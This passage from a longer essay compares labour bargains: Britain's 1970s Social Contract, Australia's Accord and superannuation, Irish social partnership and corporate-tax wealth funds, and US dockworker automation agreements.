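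Britain lost 29.5 million working days to strikes in 1979, according to the ONS, its statistics office. Only 6.5 million of those fell in the first four months, while Hansard (1980) records that an engineers' strike in the autumn, months after Labour had left office, accounted for 16 million. These dates contradict the ONS's view that the total was mainly due to the winter strikes. Days lost that winter still ran at about twice the monthly rate of 1978, and the strikes hit food supplies and hospitals, which the public noticed more than a stoppage in an engineering works.

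### Why the TUC could not bind the shop floor

British trade unions had about 13 million members in the late 1970s, most of them in unions that belonged to the TUC. The TUC was large enough to be close to an encompassing organisation in Olson's sense. In 1975 its leaders acted as the leaders of such an organisation would, accepting a cut in real wages to stop inflation, but the TUC didn't negotiate anyone's pay.

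A royal commission on labour law had described the difficulty in 1968. Britain had a formal system of national agreements between unions and employers, but shop stewards, elected by workers in their own workplace, also made local deals with managers. Many of these deals were unwritten, and in practice they often overrode the national agreements. A steward's position depended on workers in the same workshop, who could see what the firm next door paid. The TUC could only ask a union in difficulty to discuss the matter, or expel it if it refused. Expulsion would have reduced the TUC's membership without changing the pay settlement.

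Some of the union leaders who supported the £6 limit had earlier given their members more power. Jack Jones of the transport workers and Hugh Scanlon of the engineers had argued for years that members should make the decisions about strikes. This made their unions more democratic, but it also left national officials less able to promise the government pay restraint.

Olson's arithmetic explains why members abandoned wage restraint even though they disliked inflation. The Ford strikers were about one in 400 British employees, so if their 17% settlement pushed up prices across the country, they bore perhaps a four-hundredth of the cost and kept the whole pay rise. Every other group of that size was in the same position, and a group that held back alone became poorer.

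Restraint could work in 1975 because each group could see that the same limit applied to everyone else. Wilson told parliament that workers who settled early in the year had a legitimate claim to protection against others who might get much more later, and he allowed no special cases. The Ford settlement removed that protection. A lorry driver who accepted 5% in January 1979 would have had to believe that other workers would do the same, even though Ford had paid 17% two months earlier.

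The employers were no more disciplined. The road haulage firms' association had told ministers it would stay within 5%, but its members were short of drivers, and it raised its offer to 13% before the national strike began. Ford accepted the sanctions rather than a longer strike. The Confederation of British Industry, the employers' peak association, protested against the sanctions and never tried to hold Ford to the norm. A stronger TUC would have helped, but it would still have had to restrain pay that many employers were willing to offer.

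Taylor's *1979 from the National Archives*, drawing on cabinet papers released much later, describes Callaghan as almost alone, trying hopelessly to deal with local strike committees and pickets. The essay *Incomes Policy Hegemony 1970s* argues that the inflation of 1974–75 had already decided the fate of the British labour movement, and that the winter of 1978–79 was only an aftershock. The figures partly support this, because the unions adopted a firm limit only after inflation was out of control, and it then took two years of falling real wages to bring it down. But inflation had fallen to 8% by 1978. A pay norm that the unions had helped to set, even one of 7 or 8%, might have lasted until an election, which is roughly what Willis concluded.

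### Australia: a pact with a tribunal behind it

Australia's unions also entered their pact after conflict over pay. Malcolm Fraser's conservative government had tried to cut real wages through the country's central wage-fixing system, and in 1981 the metalworkers' union led a campaign against this, as the blog Revitalising Labour (2021) recounts. A recession followed, and by 1983 about one worker in ten was unemployed. The metalworkers' union, which had blocked an attempt at a social contract in the 1970s, now decided that strikes would not bring back lost jobs and that its members needed a national plan for industry and a better social wage.

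The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, negotiated the Accord with the Labor Party before the election that brought Bob Hawke to power in March 1983. Humphrys sets out the terms in *Simultaneously deepening corporatism and advancing neoliberalism*. The unions promised to limit wage claims to the rise in prices and not to strike over further claims. Labor promised a larger social wage, fairer taxes, and restraint on prices and non-wage incomes. A summit of governments, unions and businesses then secured employers' support for central wage-fixing, but employers did not sign the Accord.

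The promise about prices was weak because the new Prices Surveillance Authority could monitor prices but not control them. The Accord also did not require owners to invest the profits they gained from wage restraint. In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, that investment is the main thing workers need to be sure of.

Australia, unlike Britain, had a public tribunal that had settled industrial disputes since the early twentieth century. It did so by issuing awards, legally binding rules on minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation, and in a national wage case it could raise all these pay minimums together. Because the tribunal was independent of the government, earlier governments had found it hard to use for economic policy. Once the unions and the government asked for the same thing, the tribunal usually granted it. Humphrys cites the economist Michael Beggs, who describes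 the result as a long-held dream of Australian policymakers.

Ford workers in Britain could undo the Social Contract by winning a better deal from a willing employer. Australian employers could also pay more than the award, but a union that pressed them to do so risked its place in the arbitration system. The Builders Labourers' Federation, a militant union that faced serious corruption allegations, campaigned in 1983 for pay outside the Accord. The authorities removed it from the system in 1986, cancelled its members' awards and effectively destroyed it.

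Airline pilots made a pay claim outside the system in 1989, after years of falling real wages and record airline profits. The Hawke government used the air force and foreign pilots to keep planes flying. The pilots lost, and the airlines re-employed only a few of them. The president of the ACTU said that people who left the system could not expect its protection. Australia's pact held much better than Britain's. The Labor government, with the ACTU's agreement, punished unions for making such claims, while the British government had punished employers for paying too much.

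### How the terms changed

The parties rewrote the Accord every year or two, which also helped it last. The first version tied wages fully to consumer prices and brought back universal public health insurance as Medicare. An earlier Labor government had introduced a similar scheme in 1975, and Fraser had dismantled it.

In 1985 the Australian dollar fell sharply and imports became more expensive. Under the first version of the Accord, wages would have risen with prices and added to inflation. In the second version, agreed that September, the unions accepted 2% less than the price index would have given them, in return for tax cuts and an employer contribution of 3% of pay to superannuation (workplace pension savings). Callaghan had responded to economic trouble by announcing a norm, whereas Hawke's government renegotiated with the ACTU and compensated workers for the smaller rise.

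The third version, in 1987, ended automatic indexation. It gave everyone a raise of A$10 a week and allowed up to 4% more where workers and managers agreed on ways to raise efficiency. Later versions linked pay to new job classifications and training. The sixth, in 1990, proposed letting unions negotiate with individual employers. The tribunal refused at first but accepted the idea in October 1991. Awards then set the minimum terms for company agreements.

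This weakened the pact as a way to share gains across the country. Workers with more bargaining power could now negotiate for themselves, while the others relied on the award. An eighth version, with a low-inflation target and extra payments for some workers, depended on Labor winning the 1996 election. Labor lost to John Howard's conservatives, who did not want to continue the pact.

### Wages, jobs and membership

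Real wages rose by an average of 1.2% a year between 1975 and 1982, then fell by an average of 1.0% a year between 1984 and 1991, a total of nearly 8%. Humphrys reports that they did not return to their pre-Accord level until the Accord's final year. High unemployment would have held pay down in any case, but Humphrys quotes Beggs, who reads the econometric studies as agreeing that the Accord had a substantial effect of its own.

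The labour share fell too, from roughly 60% of the income from production in the early 1980s to about 55% by the end of the decade. This measure already counts employers' superannuation contributions as pay, so the new pension savings did not make up for the fall.

Other figures improved. Inflation averaged 6.4% between 1984 and 1991, down from 10.9% between 1975 and 1982, and employees lost less than half as many days to strikes. Employment grew by 3.0% a year, up from 1.0%. Over eight years, the faster rate would increase the number of jobs by about 27%, compared with 8% at the earlier rate. Unemployment fell to about 6% before the recession of the early 1990s pushed it above 10%.

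These comparisons make the Accord look somewhat better than it was, because it began at the bottom of a recession and the rest of the world was recovering too. Its defenders could still point out that many households gained a first or second wage, paid less tax and no longer needed private health insurance. A family's income could therefore rise while the hourly wage fell, and household incomes did rise before the 1991 recession.

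Union density fell from about 51% in 1982 to 33% in 1996. It had been falling slowly since 1951, when it was 60%, but it fell nearly five times as fast under the Accord.

### Did the Accord disorganise labour?

Humphrys (2020) argues in *How Australia's Labor Movement Helped Build Neoliberalism* that this decline was part of how the Accord worked. She defines neoliberalism as the extension of competitive markets throughout the economy, and argues that in Australia it took the form of the Accord. The Hawke and Keating governments floated the currency, deregulated banks, cut tariffs and sold public companies. Her book starts from the contrast with Britain and the United States, where conservatives led similar changes, while in Australia a Labor government introduced them with the backing of the union leadership.

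Humphrys's explanation begins in the workplace. Before 1983 the metalworkers' union won pay rises through stewards and local strikes, and other workers often received similar rises afterwards. Under the Accord, ACTU officials settled wages with ministers and argued the case before the tribunal. Members had little to do, and the steward networks decayed. When employers took the meatworkers' union to court over a 1985 dispute at a Northern Territory abattoir, fines and damages came to about A$2.7 million. The meatworkers were following ACTU policy. The ACTU called for support and some unions donated money, but nobody organised a general campaign. Humphrys believes union leaders held back because a wider strike would have endangered the Accord.

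She also summarises the views of other scholars, who think the Accord restrained market reform. Ahlquist compares Australia with New Zealand, Britain and the United States and finds that the pact softened the effects of reform. Spies-Butcher calls the outcome a pragmatic accommodation between markets and equity. Peetz describes two sets of ideas competing inside the government, each winning some of the time. On this view, unions could not have stopped the restructuring, and the Accord won them health care and pensions they would not otherwise have had.

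Membership figures alone cannot show whether pacts cause unions to lose members. British unions had no pact after 1979, and their membership fell from about 13 million to about 8 million by 1996, so unions without a pact could lose just as heavily. Most Swedish employees stayed in their unions through decades of central wage-setting, but those unions also ran the unemployment insurance funds, which gave people a reason to join unrelated to the workplace.

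Australian unions had no such attraction. Award wages, Medicare and superannuation went to members and non-members alike, so the ACTU's successes gave a young worker no particular reason to pay union fees. Humphrys argues convincingly that the pact removed much of what members did and put nothing in its place, but her broader claim that the loss of power was the core of the project from the start is less convincing. The metalworkers' union joined the pact because a recession was destroying its members' jobs, and continued militancy would not obviously have kept those members either.

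Whatever the cause, the unions lost leverage and did not regain it. By 1996 only about a third of employees were members, there were fewer active stewards, and the government had no obligation to the unions. In the repeated game, a side that has kept an agreement for thirteen years should be able to punish a breach in the fourteenth. The ACTU was in a poor position to do so, partly because the way it had kept the agreement had weakened it.

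### Superannuation as deferred wages

The Australian bargain also included workplace pensions, which before the 1980s had mostly gone to public servants and better-paid men. In 1986 the tribunal agreed that awards could include employer contributions of up to 3% of pay, in place of part of a pay rise that unions were claiming. For a worker on A$400 a week, that meant up to A$12 a week in savings that couldn't be withdrawn until retirement. Employers still bore the cost, but because workers couldn't spend the money right away, it added less to inflation than a wage rise would have.

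These savings were therefore deferred wages. Australian workers funded their accounts by giving up pay, while owners kept the profits that came from wage restraint. The Swedish plan for wage-earner funds would have paid for the shares out of company profits.

In 1991 the tribunal refused the further 3% that the unions and the government wanted. Parliament then passed a law in 1992 that required employers to contribute for nearly all employees, starting at 3 or 4% of pay depending on the employer's size. The change from award to statute mattered because awards depended on a tribunal that could change its mind and on unions strong enough to enforce them. The law covered workplaces that had never had a union, and it stayed in force after the Accord ended.

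The rate rose to 9% in 2002, under Howard, and reached 12% in July 2025. APRA (2026), the regulator of Australia's banks and pension funds, puts total superannuation assets at A$4,767 billion in June 2026, more than a year of the country's output. Much of this comes from voluntary saving, investment returns and contributions made long after the Accord, so the total doesn't measure what workers received for their restraint in the 1980s.

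Later governments interfered with the scheme. Howard dropped a plan by Paul Keating, Hawke's successor, to add contributions from workers and the Treasury, and another conservative government delayed the rise to 12% by several years. Both decisions affected promised future contributions, which parliament can revise. Neither government took back money already vested in workers' accounts.

Little of what British workers received in the 1970s had this protection. The food subsidies and price controls ended, and Thatcher's government brought back legal limits on strikes. Some measures survived, such as child benefit and a law on workplace safety. In 1978 the same Labour government introduced a state pension linked to earnings, the closest British parallel to superannuation. But workers had no individual accounts. The government promised to pay the pensions out of future taxes, and the Conservatives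 cut the scheme in 1986, before most workers had built up much entitlement.

Medicare complicates the comparison because it survived without individual accounts, although its first version did not survive. By 1996 Australians had used the second version for twelve years, and Howard promised before the election to keep it. A benefit seems to be safer when millions of people would notice losing it, a protection the Swedish funds lacked. Giving people accounts in their own names, with balances they can see, is a particularly reliable way to ensure they would notice.

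The accounts distribute wealth in proportion to wages. At the current rate, an employer pays A$7,200 a year into the account of someone who earns A$60,000 and A$21,600 for someone who earns A$180,000. A person who spends ten years caring for children or out of work receives no contributions for those years, only any investment returns on earlier savings.

The accounts also give workers little collective power. Unions nominate directors to the boards of many industry funds, which began as joint ventures with employers' associations. Vergara (2026), in *Superannuation assets inch to nearly $4.8tn*, reports that these funds hold A$1.8 trillion, or 38% of total superannuation assets. But the law requires directors to serve members' financial interests, so a union cannot use the shares to support a pay claim or keep a factory open. Another 23% is in funds that individuals and families run for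 themselves. Australian workers have gained personal wealth but little say over companies, nearly the reverse of Meidner's plan, which would have given Swedish workers votes and no personal wealth.

Because contributions are a percentage of pay, new contributions would shrink if advanced AI reduced wages or employment, even while the companies in which the funds hold shares became more valuable. Australians near retirement would gain from their existing balances, but those just starting work would have almost nothing invested.

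## Ireland, 1987 to 2009: a pact in an economy led by foreign technology firms

Ireland's social pact lasted 22 years, nine more than Australia's, although conditions there look much less favourable. No tribunal could hold Irish unions to a national wage, and the union movement was about as divided as Britain's. Much of the country's growth came from foreign companies, largely American makers of computers, electronics and medicines, and most of the newer foreign firms refused to deal with unions.

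### The bargain of 1987

In the 1980s, payments on the national debt grew to about a third of Irish tax revenue. Investment was stagnant, and unemployment kept rising even though many people were emigrating. Employers and unions had bargained company by company since 1981, and real take-home pay had fallen. Charles Haughey formed a minority government in 1987 and pushed hard for a national agreement. The unions were in a weak position, but weakened unions have often obtained pacts, usually on poorer terms.

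The Programme for National Recovery ran from 1988 to 1990. Each year it allowed a pay rise of 3% on the first £120 of weekly wages and 2% on anything above that, so someone earning £200 a week got a rise of £5.20 a week, or 2.6%, in the first year. In return, the government cut income tax and maintained the real value of welfare benefits.

Baccaro and Simoni's *Centralized Wage Bargaining and the “Celtic Tiger” Phenomenon* (2006) reports that most member unions of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions (ICTU) voted against the pact. It passed only because the biggest general unions and the main public-sector unions supported it. Craft unions thought they could get more from profitable firms by bargaining on their own. Employers also had doubts, because they expected company-level bargaining to hold wages down more effectively. They fully supported the pact only once it had clearly worked.

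By 2003 there had been five more agreements, each for about three years, and a seventh followed in 2006. Before each round, unions, employers and government met in the National Economic and Social Council, a statutory body, to agree on an analysis of the economy. The agreements came to cover welfare and training as well as pay, and voluntary groups joined the talks from 1996. Unions gained a say in most areas of public policy, but not in what companies did with their profits.

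The tax cuts lowered the tax on a single person earning the average industrial wage from 40% of pay in 1987 to 24.2% in 1999. Take-home pay rose from £60 to £75.80 per £100 of gross pay, a gain of 26% that cost the employer nothing. Together with small pay rises and low inflation, the cuts raised real take-home pay every year from 1988 to 1999, whereas British workers under the Social Contract had taken a real pay cut for two years.

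The ICTU had 52 member unions in 1995 and, like the TUC, could do little to a disobedient one except expel it. In the 1970s, Irish national agreements broke down much as Britain's did. The Irish agreements gave low-paid workers larger percentage rises, and better-paid workers then won the difference back in company deals. Between 1970 and 1977, the national terms would have raised men's hourly earnings by 142% in high-paying industries and 163% in low-paying ones. Earnings actually rose by 216% in the high-paying industries and 212% in the low-paying ones.

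The agreements after 1987 gave nearly everyone the same percentage raise, so skilled workers kept their pay advantage and had no need to win it back. Baccaro and Simoni also credit the unions' internal votes. Leaders who lost a vote accepted the majority's decision because they feared that if they defied it, opponents inside their own unions would do the same to them. Manufacturing pay drifted above the national terms by only about 1% a year, compared with 3.5 to 4.5% in Sweden when its central bargaining was strongest.

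### How wage restraint reached firms without unions

Since the 1940s, Irish workers had judged their pay rises against a "going rate" set in periodic rounds of bargaining. After 1981, foreign companies often set that rate, because they could afford to agree to large rises early. Domestic firms then had to match rises they could not afford. Between 1980 and 1987, employment grew by 22% in the mostly foreign-owned "modern" industries and fell by 27% in the "traditional" ones, in what economists called the "Irish disease".

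Baccaro and Simoni repeated the comparison for 1985 to 1998. Their modern group includes pharmaceuticals, computers, electrical and instrument engineering, and a few kinds of food processing, such as making cola concentrate.

| Growth, 1985–1998 | Modern industries | Traditional industries |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 203% | 40% |
| Real hourly wages | 41% | 45% |
| Employment | 116% | 8% |

Wages in both the modern and the traditional industries rose roughly in line with productivity in the traditional ones. In real terms, the wage cost of a unit of output therefore fell by about 53% in the modern industries and rose by about 4% in the traditional ones. A national agreement now set the going rate at a level weak domestic firms could afford, and the strongest foreign firms paid no more than that.

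The agreements had no legal force in a company without a union. Of the American multinationals that had set up in Ireland since the mid-1980s, 85% did not recognise a union. The state's investment agency had once made union recognition a condition of its grants, but dropped it to attract these companies.

Some of these companies belonged to the employers' peak association, IBEC, and one of its directors told Baccaro and Simoni that membership bound them to the national terms. Baccaro and Simoni suggest that others may have paid the national increase because they could expect their staff to accept what workers in unionised firms nearby were getting. They also consider whether the companies' personnel policies, some of which were meant to keep unions out, had separated pay from productivity.

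Using data that link employees to their employers, McGuinness, Kelly and O'Connell found in *The Impact of Wage Bargaining Regime on Firm-Level Competitiveness and Wage Inequality* that central bargaining reduced labour costs in both Irish and foreign-owned firms, and by more in the foreign-owned ones. This supports the claim that multinationals benefited most. It also suggests that the national norm didn't reach everyone, because if it had, firms outside central bargaining would have had similar labour costs.

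Irish unions had almost no leverage over companies where they had no members. These companies could benefit from wage restraint without promising anything in return, and the government compensated workers through the tax system. The unions also had no way to make foreign owners invest their profits, although the owners did invest heavily in this period.

### The pact and the boom

Unemployment fell from 16.2% in 1988 to 4.2% in 2000, and real GDP grew by 132%, compared with 32% in the European Union. In a 1999 poll, 78% of respondents thought that social partnership, the Irish name for the system, had been important to this success.

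Many Irish economists disagreed. Bradley and colleagues argued in 1991 that prices, taxes, unemployment and productivity explained wages after 1987 as they had before, and that the pact's main benefit was therefore fewer strikes. Fitz Gerald thought that central bargaining had only confirmed what the market would have produced anyway, because migration and the growing number of women in work kept labour plentiful. Murphy attributed much of the growth to American companies that wanted a base in Europe before the single market was completed in 1992. Ireland offered them very low corporate taxes and an educated, English-speaking workforce.

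Baccaro and Simoni summarise these views and reply that unemployment was also high and rising between 1981 and 1987, yet wage costs grew in all but the most advanced industries. They add that Ireland had almost as many American factories in 1985 as in 1998. *Ireland and the European Economic and Monetary Union* treats wage restraint as part of a combination with a firm exchange-rate policy and an industrial policy aimed at exports.

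The reply to the sceptics is convincing about wages but less so about the boom, which the pact seems to have done more to spread than to start. If real wages in the modern industries had risen twice as fast, by 82%, while productivity rose 203%, the wage cost of a unit of output would still have fallen by 40%. The productivity figure is probably too high, because multinationals book profits in Ireland to save tax, but most foreign firms could have afforded much larger pay rises and kept expanding. Domestic firms had no such margin, and would probably have kept cutting jobs if they had still been matching foreign firms' pay rises.

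Workers' incomes grew, but owners' incomes grew much faster. The labour share fell from 71% of GDP in 1987 to 56.9% in 2000, a far steeper drop than Australia's. GDP includes the profits that multinationals send abroad, so gross national product (GNP), which leaves them out, is a fairer measure. Measured against GNP, the labour share fell just as much, from roughly 79% to roughly 65%. Pay also became more unequal, but household incomes did not, partly because many women from poorer households took jobs.

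Union density fell from about half of employees around 1990 to about a third by 2009. In manufacturing and other production industries, it fell from 54.3% in 1992 to 46.9% in 1998, while in public administration it stayed at about 74%. Around 2000, an estimated 55% of the ICTU's members worked in the public sector. They had benefited from the pact, receiving special awards on top of the national increases.

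### The break in 2009

After 2000, Ireland's growth depended increasingly on construction and property lending. The parties made their last national wage agreement in September 2008, with pay rises of 6% over 21 months. That month, the government also guaranteed the debts of the country's banks. Tax revenue fell by about 30% between 2007 and 2009, and unemployment rose from under 5% to about 13%.

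Talks on a joint response failed in February 2009, and the government imposed a pension levy on public servants that averaged about 7% of pay. In the autumn it sought another large saving on the public pay bill. The unions held a one-day strike in November, then offered 12 days of unpaid leave in place of a pay cut. Ministers considered the offer, but members of their party objected, and the talks ended on 4 December. The budget five days later cut public pay by 5% on the first €30,000, 7.5% on the next €40,000 and more above that. Someone on €50,000 lost €3,000 a year. IBEC withdrew from the national wage agreement later that month.

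The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Aidan Regan argue that the unions could no longer threaten strikes that the government feared or deliver public support for its policies. Union membership had shrunk most in private industry, so a national strike would have hurt schools and hospitals more than exports. The multinationals kept exporting through the crisis, and few of their workers belonged to a union.

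Unemployment had been even higher in 1987, when the government badly wanted a deal. It needed wage restraint from thousands of private employers and their workers, which it could not order by law, but it could offer tax cuts in exchange. In 2009 it most needed to cut the pay of its own employees, which parliament could do in a single vote. Private employers could now freeze pay without a pact because so many people were out of work. The government also had no money for tax cuts. In terms of the repeated game, the fallbacks of the government and employers had both improved relative to an agreement that had become expensive to keep.

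The government still needed some cooperation from its own staff, so in 2010 it promised public-service unions that it would not cut pay again for four years, in return for changes in working practices and no strikes. A second public-service deal followed in 2013, but there was no new national pact. Regan, comparing Ireland with Italy, argues that prime ministers had used pacts to gain more freedom to act, and that after the euro crisis they gained it through broad coalition governments that left the unions out. Unions went back to bargaining with individual companies, and *Social partnership, company-level collective bargaining and union revitalization in Ireland* (Paolucci and Roche, 2024) describes how four major unions tried to involve their members and activists again.

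### Taxing the profits without a pact

The foreign companies stayed, and their profits became a major source of public revenue. Corporation tax rose by 17% in 2025 to almost €33 billion, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of the €137 billion in total tax receipts reported in The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) links the record €10.8 billion in corporation tax collected in November 2026 to better-than-expected earnings in the technology sector.

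Microsoft, Apple and the drugmaker Eli Lilly pay almost half of Ireland's corporation tax. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) puts Eli Lilly's payments at about €5.8 billion in 2025, or 18% of the total, and Microsoft's share at about 17% over two years. The Council, an independent budget watchdog, considers €20 billion of the receipts expected in 2026 potentially temporary. Without that money, the €9 billion surplus forecast for the year would be an €11 billion deficit.

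Since 2024 the state has put part of the revenue into the Future Ireland Fund to help pay for an ageing population from 2041. This is a public wealth fund, which means it is publicly owned and holds shares or other assets for a population. By law it receives 0.8% of GDP a year, which came to €4.1 billion in 2025, or about an eighth of that year's corporation tax. The NTMA (2026), the state agency that manages the fund, expects it to hold about €17 billion at the end of 2026. The Irish Times reported in *NTMA picks Amundi, BlackRock, State Street and UBS for new wealth funds* (2026) that the fund will initially keep 80% of its assets in shares and has a target of €100 billion by 2035. The finance minister, Simon Harris, wants to add an extra €1 billion in 2027.

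No union or employer had to agree to any of this. The arrangement also needs few workers. Employment in the technology sector has been roughly flat over the past year, while the tax receipts have kept growing. A government can collect such a tax even where unions have no leverage.

However, the public's claim on the money is fairly weak. Unlike Australian superannuation, the fund has no individual accounts and gives nobody a vested claim, and the law allows the state to reduce or stop contributions if the economy deteriorates. Most of the tax never reaches the fund. On current plans, the government will spend €7 of every €8 it collects in corporation tax between 2027 and 2030. In a letter to Harris in August, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026) warned that after 2027 the state would have to borrow to make some of its contributions.

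The revenue also depends on where a few companies choose to report their profits, which they can change without moving many employees. Much of the profit comes from sales in other countries, so most governments could not raise money on this scale by copying Ireland's tax policy.

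## American docks, 1960 to 2025: selling consent to machines

American dockworkers have several times negotiated a price for letting machines replace workers. None of the national pacts set such a price; they mostly traded pay restraint for social policy. The dockworkers' unions settled the terms for introducing labour-saving equipment on the Pacific coast in 1960 and on the East and Gulf Coasts in 2024–25. These were sectional bargains in one industry, and no government signed them. But they show how much workers can charge for their consent to automation, and they make it fairly easy to see who received the money.

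### The rules that employers bought

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) represents dockworkers on the Pacific coast. It bargains with the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and the firms that load ships. By the 1950s the union's contracts and customs limited how employers could organise the work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966) describes some of these rules. Each hatch customarily had eight longshoremen, four working while four rested. For many goods, a sling load could not exceed 2,100 pounds. Longshoremen had to unload goods from one pallet onto the pier and restack them on another before loading them onto the ship.

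Such rules created unnecessary work for a small group at everyone else's expense, as Olson's theory would predict, and the union could give them up in exchange for money. Employers had talked since the early 1950s of sharing the gains from mechanisation. In May 1960 they instead offered a guaranteed wage in return for the freedom to change how the work was done. The union accepted the principle, but the two sides then argued for months over exactly what the union would give up and how much the employers should pay.

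The union and the employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, use labour-saving devices, and stop hiring unnecessary men or handling cargo twice. Employers now needed a minimum of four men in the hold where machines moved the cargo, but still needed eight for loading by hand. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until the grievance procedure reached a decision. The union kept its safety rules and the right to object to speed-up, meaning a heavier workload for the individual worker.

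### A price of one shift a month

The employers had put $1.5 million into a fund in 1959. They now promised another $5 million a year for five and a half years, bringing the total to $29 million. The agreement also prohibited layoffs of fully registered longshoremen because of automation.

At least $11 million of the fund was meant to guarantee earnings. If mechanisation reduced a port's average hours below 35 a week, a fully registered man could receive up to $400 for each four-week period. He got nothing if hours fell because trade was poor. Most of the rest paid for retirement and for death and disability benefits. A man who reached 65 with 25 years of service received $7,920 on top of his pension, about 305 shifts' pay at the basic rate of 1961. He could also retire from 62 and take the money in monthly instalments.

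If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, or refused to follow an arbitrator's ruling, employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day. This is almost exactly $5 million divided by 365, so the union could lose only the money for the days of the breach.

The price looks low compared with what the employers stood to save. A normal shift paid six hours at the basic rate and two at time and a half, which came to $25.38 in 1960. Five million dollars a year would pay for about 197,000 shifts, or 12 for each of the industry's roughly 16,400 workers in 1958. Employers would recover the payment from wages alone if the new rules saved one shift a month per worker. This was not a demanding target, since half the men in a hold had customarily been resting at any time.

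Hartman's book-length study of the agreement, *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), describes how relaxing restrictive work rules raised efficiency. At first, much of the saving seems to have come from men working harder rather than from machines. Air Freight News recounts that the ILWU accused employers of raising output by increasing workloads, and that in 1963 the union's leader, Harry Bridges, demanded forklifts and other machinery to relieve the strain. The employers resisted, although they had paid for the right to mechanise.

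### The people outside the agreement

The memorandum limited its benefits to "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, the Class A men who had first call on work. Class B men, who were on probation, and casual workers, whom employers hired by the day when registered men were scarce, could not draw on the fund. The new rules reduced their chances of work too, probably by more than those of Class A men, since they were last in line.

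The largest group of losers was the people who were never hired. The ILWU's West Coast workforce fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), while the union and employers jointly restricted hiring. About 5,000 jobs, or 31% of the total, disappeared without layoffs of fully registered men. The people who would otherwise have filled those jobs had no vote on the agreement and received nothing from it.

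In the union's defense, some of the lost jobs would have consisted partly of resting while four other men worked, and a union's first duty is to its members. But unlike LO in Sweden, the ILWU had little reason to care where the next generation of would-be longshoremen found work.

### Containers and the strike of 1971

The 1960 agreement dealt mainly with slings, pallets and gangs of men in the hold. Shipping containers, which cranes lift fully loaded, made the employers' new rights much more valuable. Productivity on the West Coast rose most steeply in the late 1960s, when containers came into wide use. The union had sold its consent for a fixed sum, so the payment did not rise with the savings, whereas it would have under a profit-sharing deal such as Samsung's in 2026.

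Containers also allowed cargo packing to move from the docks to inland warehouses, where workers often belonged to another union, the Teamsters. In 1969 the PMA agreed that ILWU members would pack and unpack containers of mixed cargo, but the agreement did not cover containers filled at factories, which were the vast majority.

When the contract came up for renewal, the union's opening demands included a raise of $1 an hour in each of two years, 40 hours' guaranteed work or pay, pensions of $500 a month and control of all waterfront work, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972). The talks failed, and on 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* for 1969–75, the conflict centred on the loss of work to containers and the dispute over who should pack them.

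The strike closed the ports for 134 days in total. President Nixon obtained a court injunction that sent the men back to work in October, but they walked out again in January 1972. They settled in February, while Congress was considering a law to impose arbitration. Under the settlement, employers guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to Class A men and, for the first time, 18 hours' pay to Class B men. They capped the cost of the guarantee at $5.2 million a year, close to the 1960 figure even though consumer prices had risen by about 40% since then.

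The employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained, and in May 1972 a federal judge ruled the tax illegal. The government's Pay Board had already cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. Even the power to stop every ship on the coast did not let the longshoremen get back work that had moved inland.

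During the strike, the union and the companies also fought over about 300 "steady men", skilled workers whom companies employed almost permanently instead of taking whomever the union's hiring hall sent. The companies wanted to choose these men themselves. As machines became more complex, more of the union's leverage depended on a few operators, and the hiring hall helped keep them from becoming loyal mainly to one employer. An arbitrator allowed the practice in 1972 but limited each man to 22 days a month with one company.

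### Rights that stayed sold

Employers promised the $5 million a year only for a limited time, but the right they bought with it has lasted. The current West Coast contract, quoted in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), still bars the union from interfering with employers' right "to change methods of work to utilize labor-saving devices". The wording is nearly the same as in 1960.

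Later contracts extended the 1960 agreement. In 2002 employers won broader rights to modernise. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reports that in exchange the yearly pension for someone with at least 35 years of service was to rise from $39,900 to $63,000. In 2008 employers gained the right to automate terminals, which a Pacific Maritime Association (2019) letter traces to the 1960 agreement. Driverless vehicles then eliminated hundreds of jobs at Californian ports, according to Fortune (2024). In 2023 the ILWU tried to offset the rights it had given away. S&P Global reported that the union had less success with this than with pay, although it secured a set number of mechanics at automated terminals.

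The workers who remained have done very well. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) gives average earnings of $243,000 in 2024 for full-time registered members. That figure includes overtime and foremen's higher pay, and employers have an interest in publicising it. A longshoreman who worked 250 basic shifts in 1960 earned about $6,300, or roughly $67,000 in 2024 prices.

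### The East Coast settlement of 2024–25

On the East and Gulf Coasts a separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). In 1960 the ILA also obtained a payment for containers, in the form of a $1 royalty per ton of containerised cargo that its members had not packed. Unlike the West Coast fund, royalty income grew with container traffic. The rate stayed at $1 while prices rose more than tenfold, and the ILA added further royalties in the 1970s.

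The contract expired on 30 September 2024 and the union struck for three days, its first coastwide stoppage since 1977. Reports put the number of strikers between 20,000 and 45,000, and FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* puts the number of container workers under the agreement at 24,000. President Biden declined to seek the kind of injunction Nixon had used. The strike ended after the employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years.

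According to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025), the pay deal depended on an agreement about automation by 15 January. Talks broke down in November over semi-automated cranes. The union's leaders then met President-elect Donald Trump, who publicly supported them. The union and the employers settled a week before the deadline. Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract.

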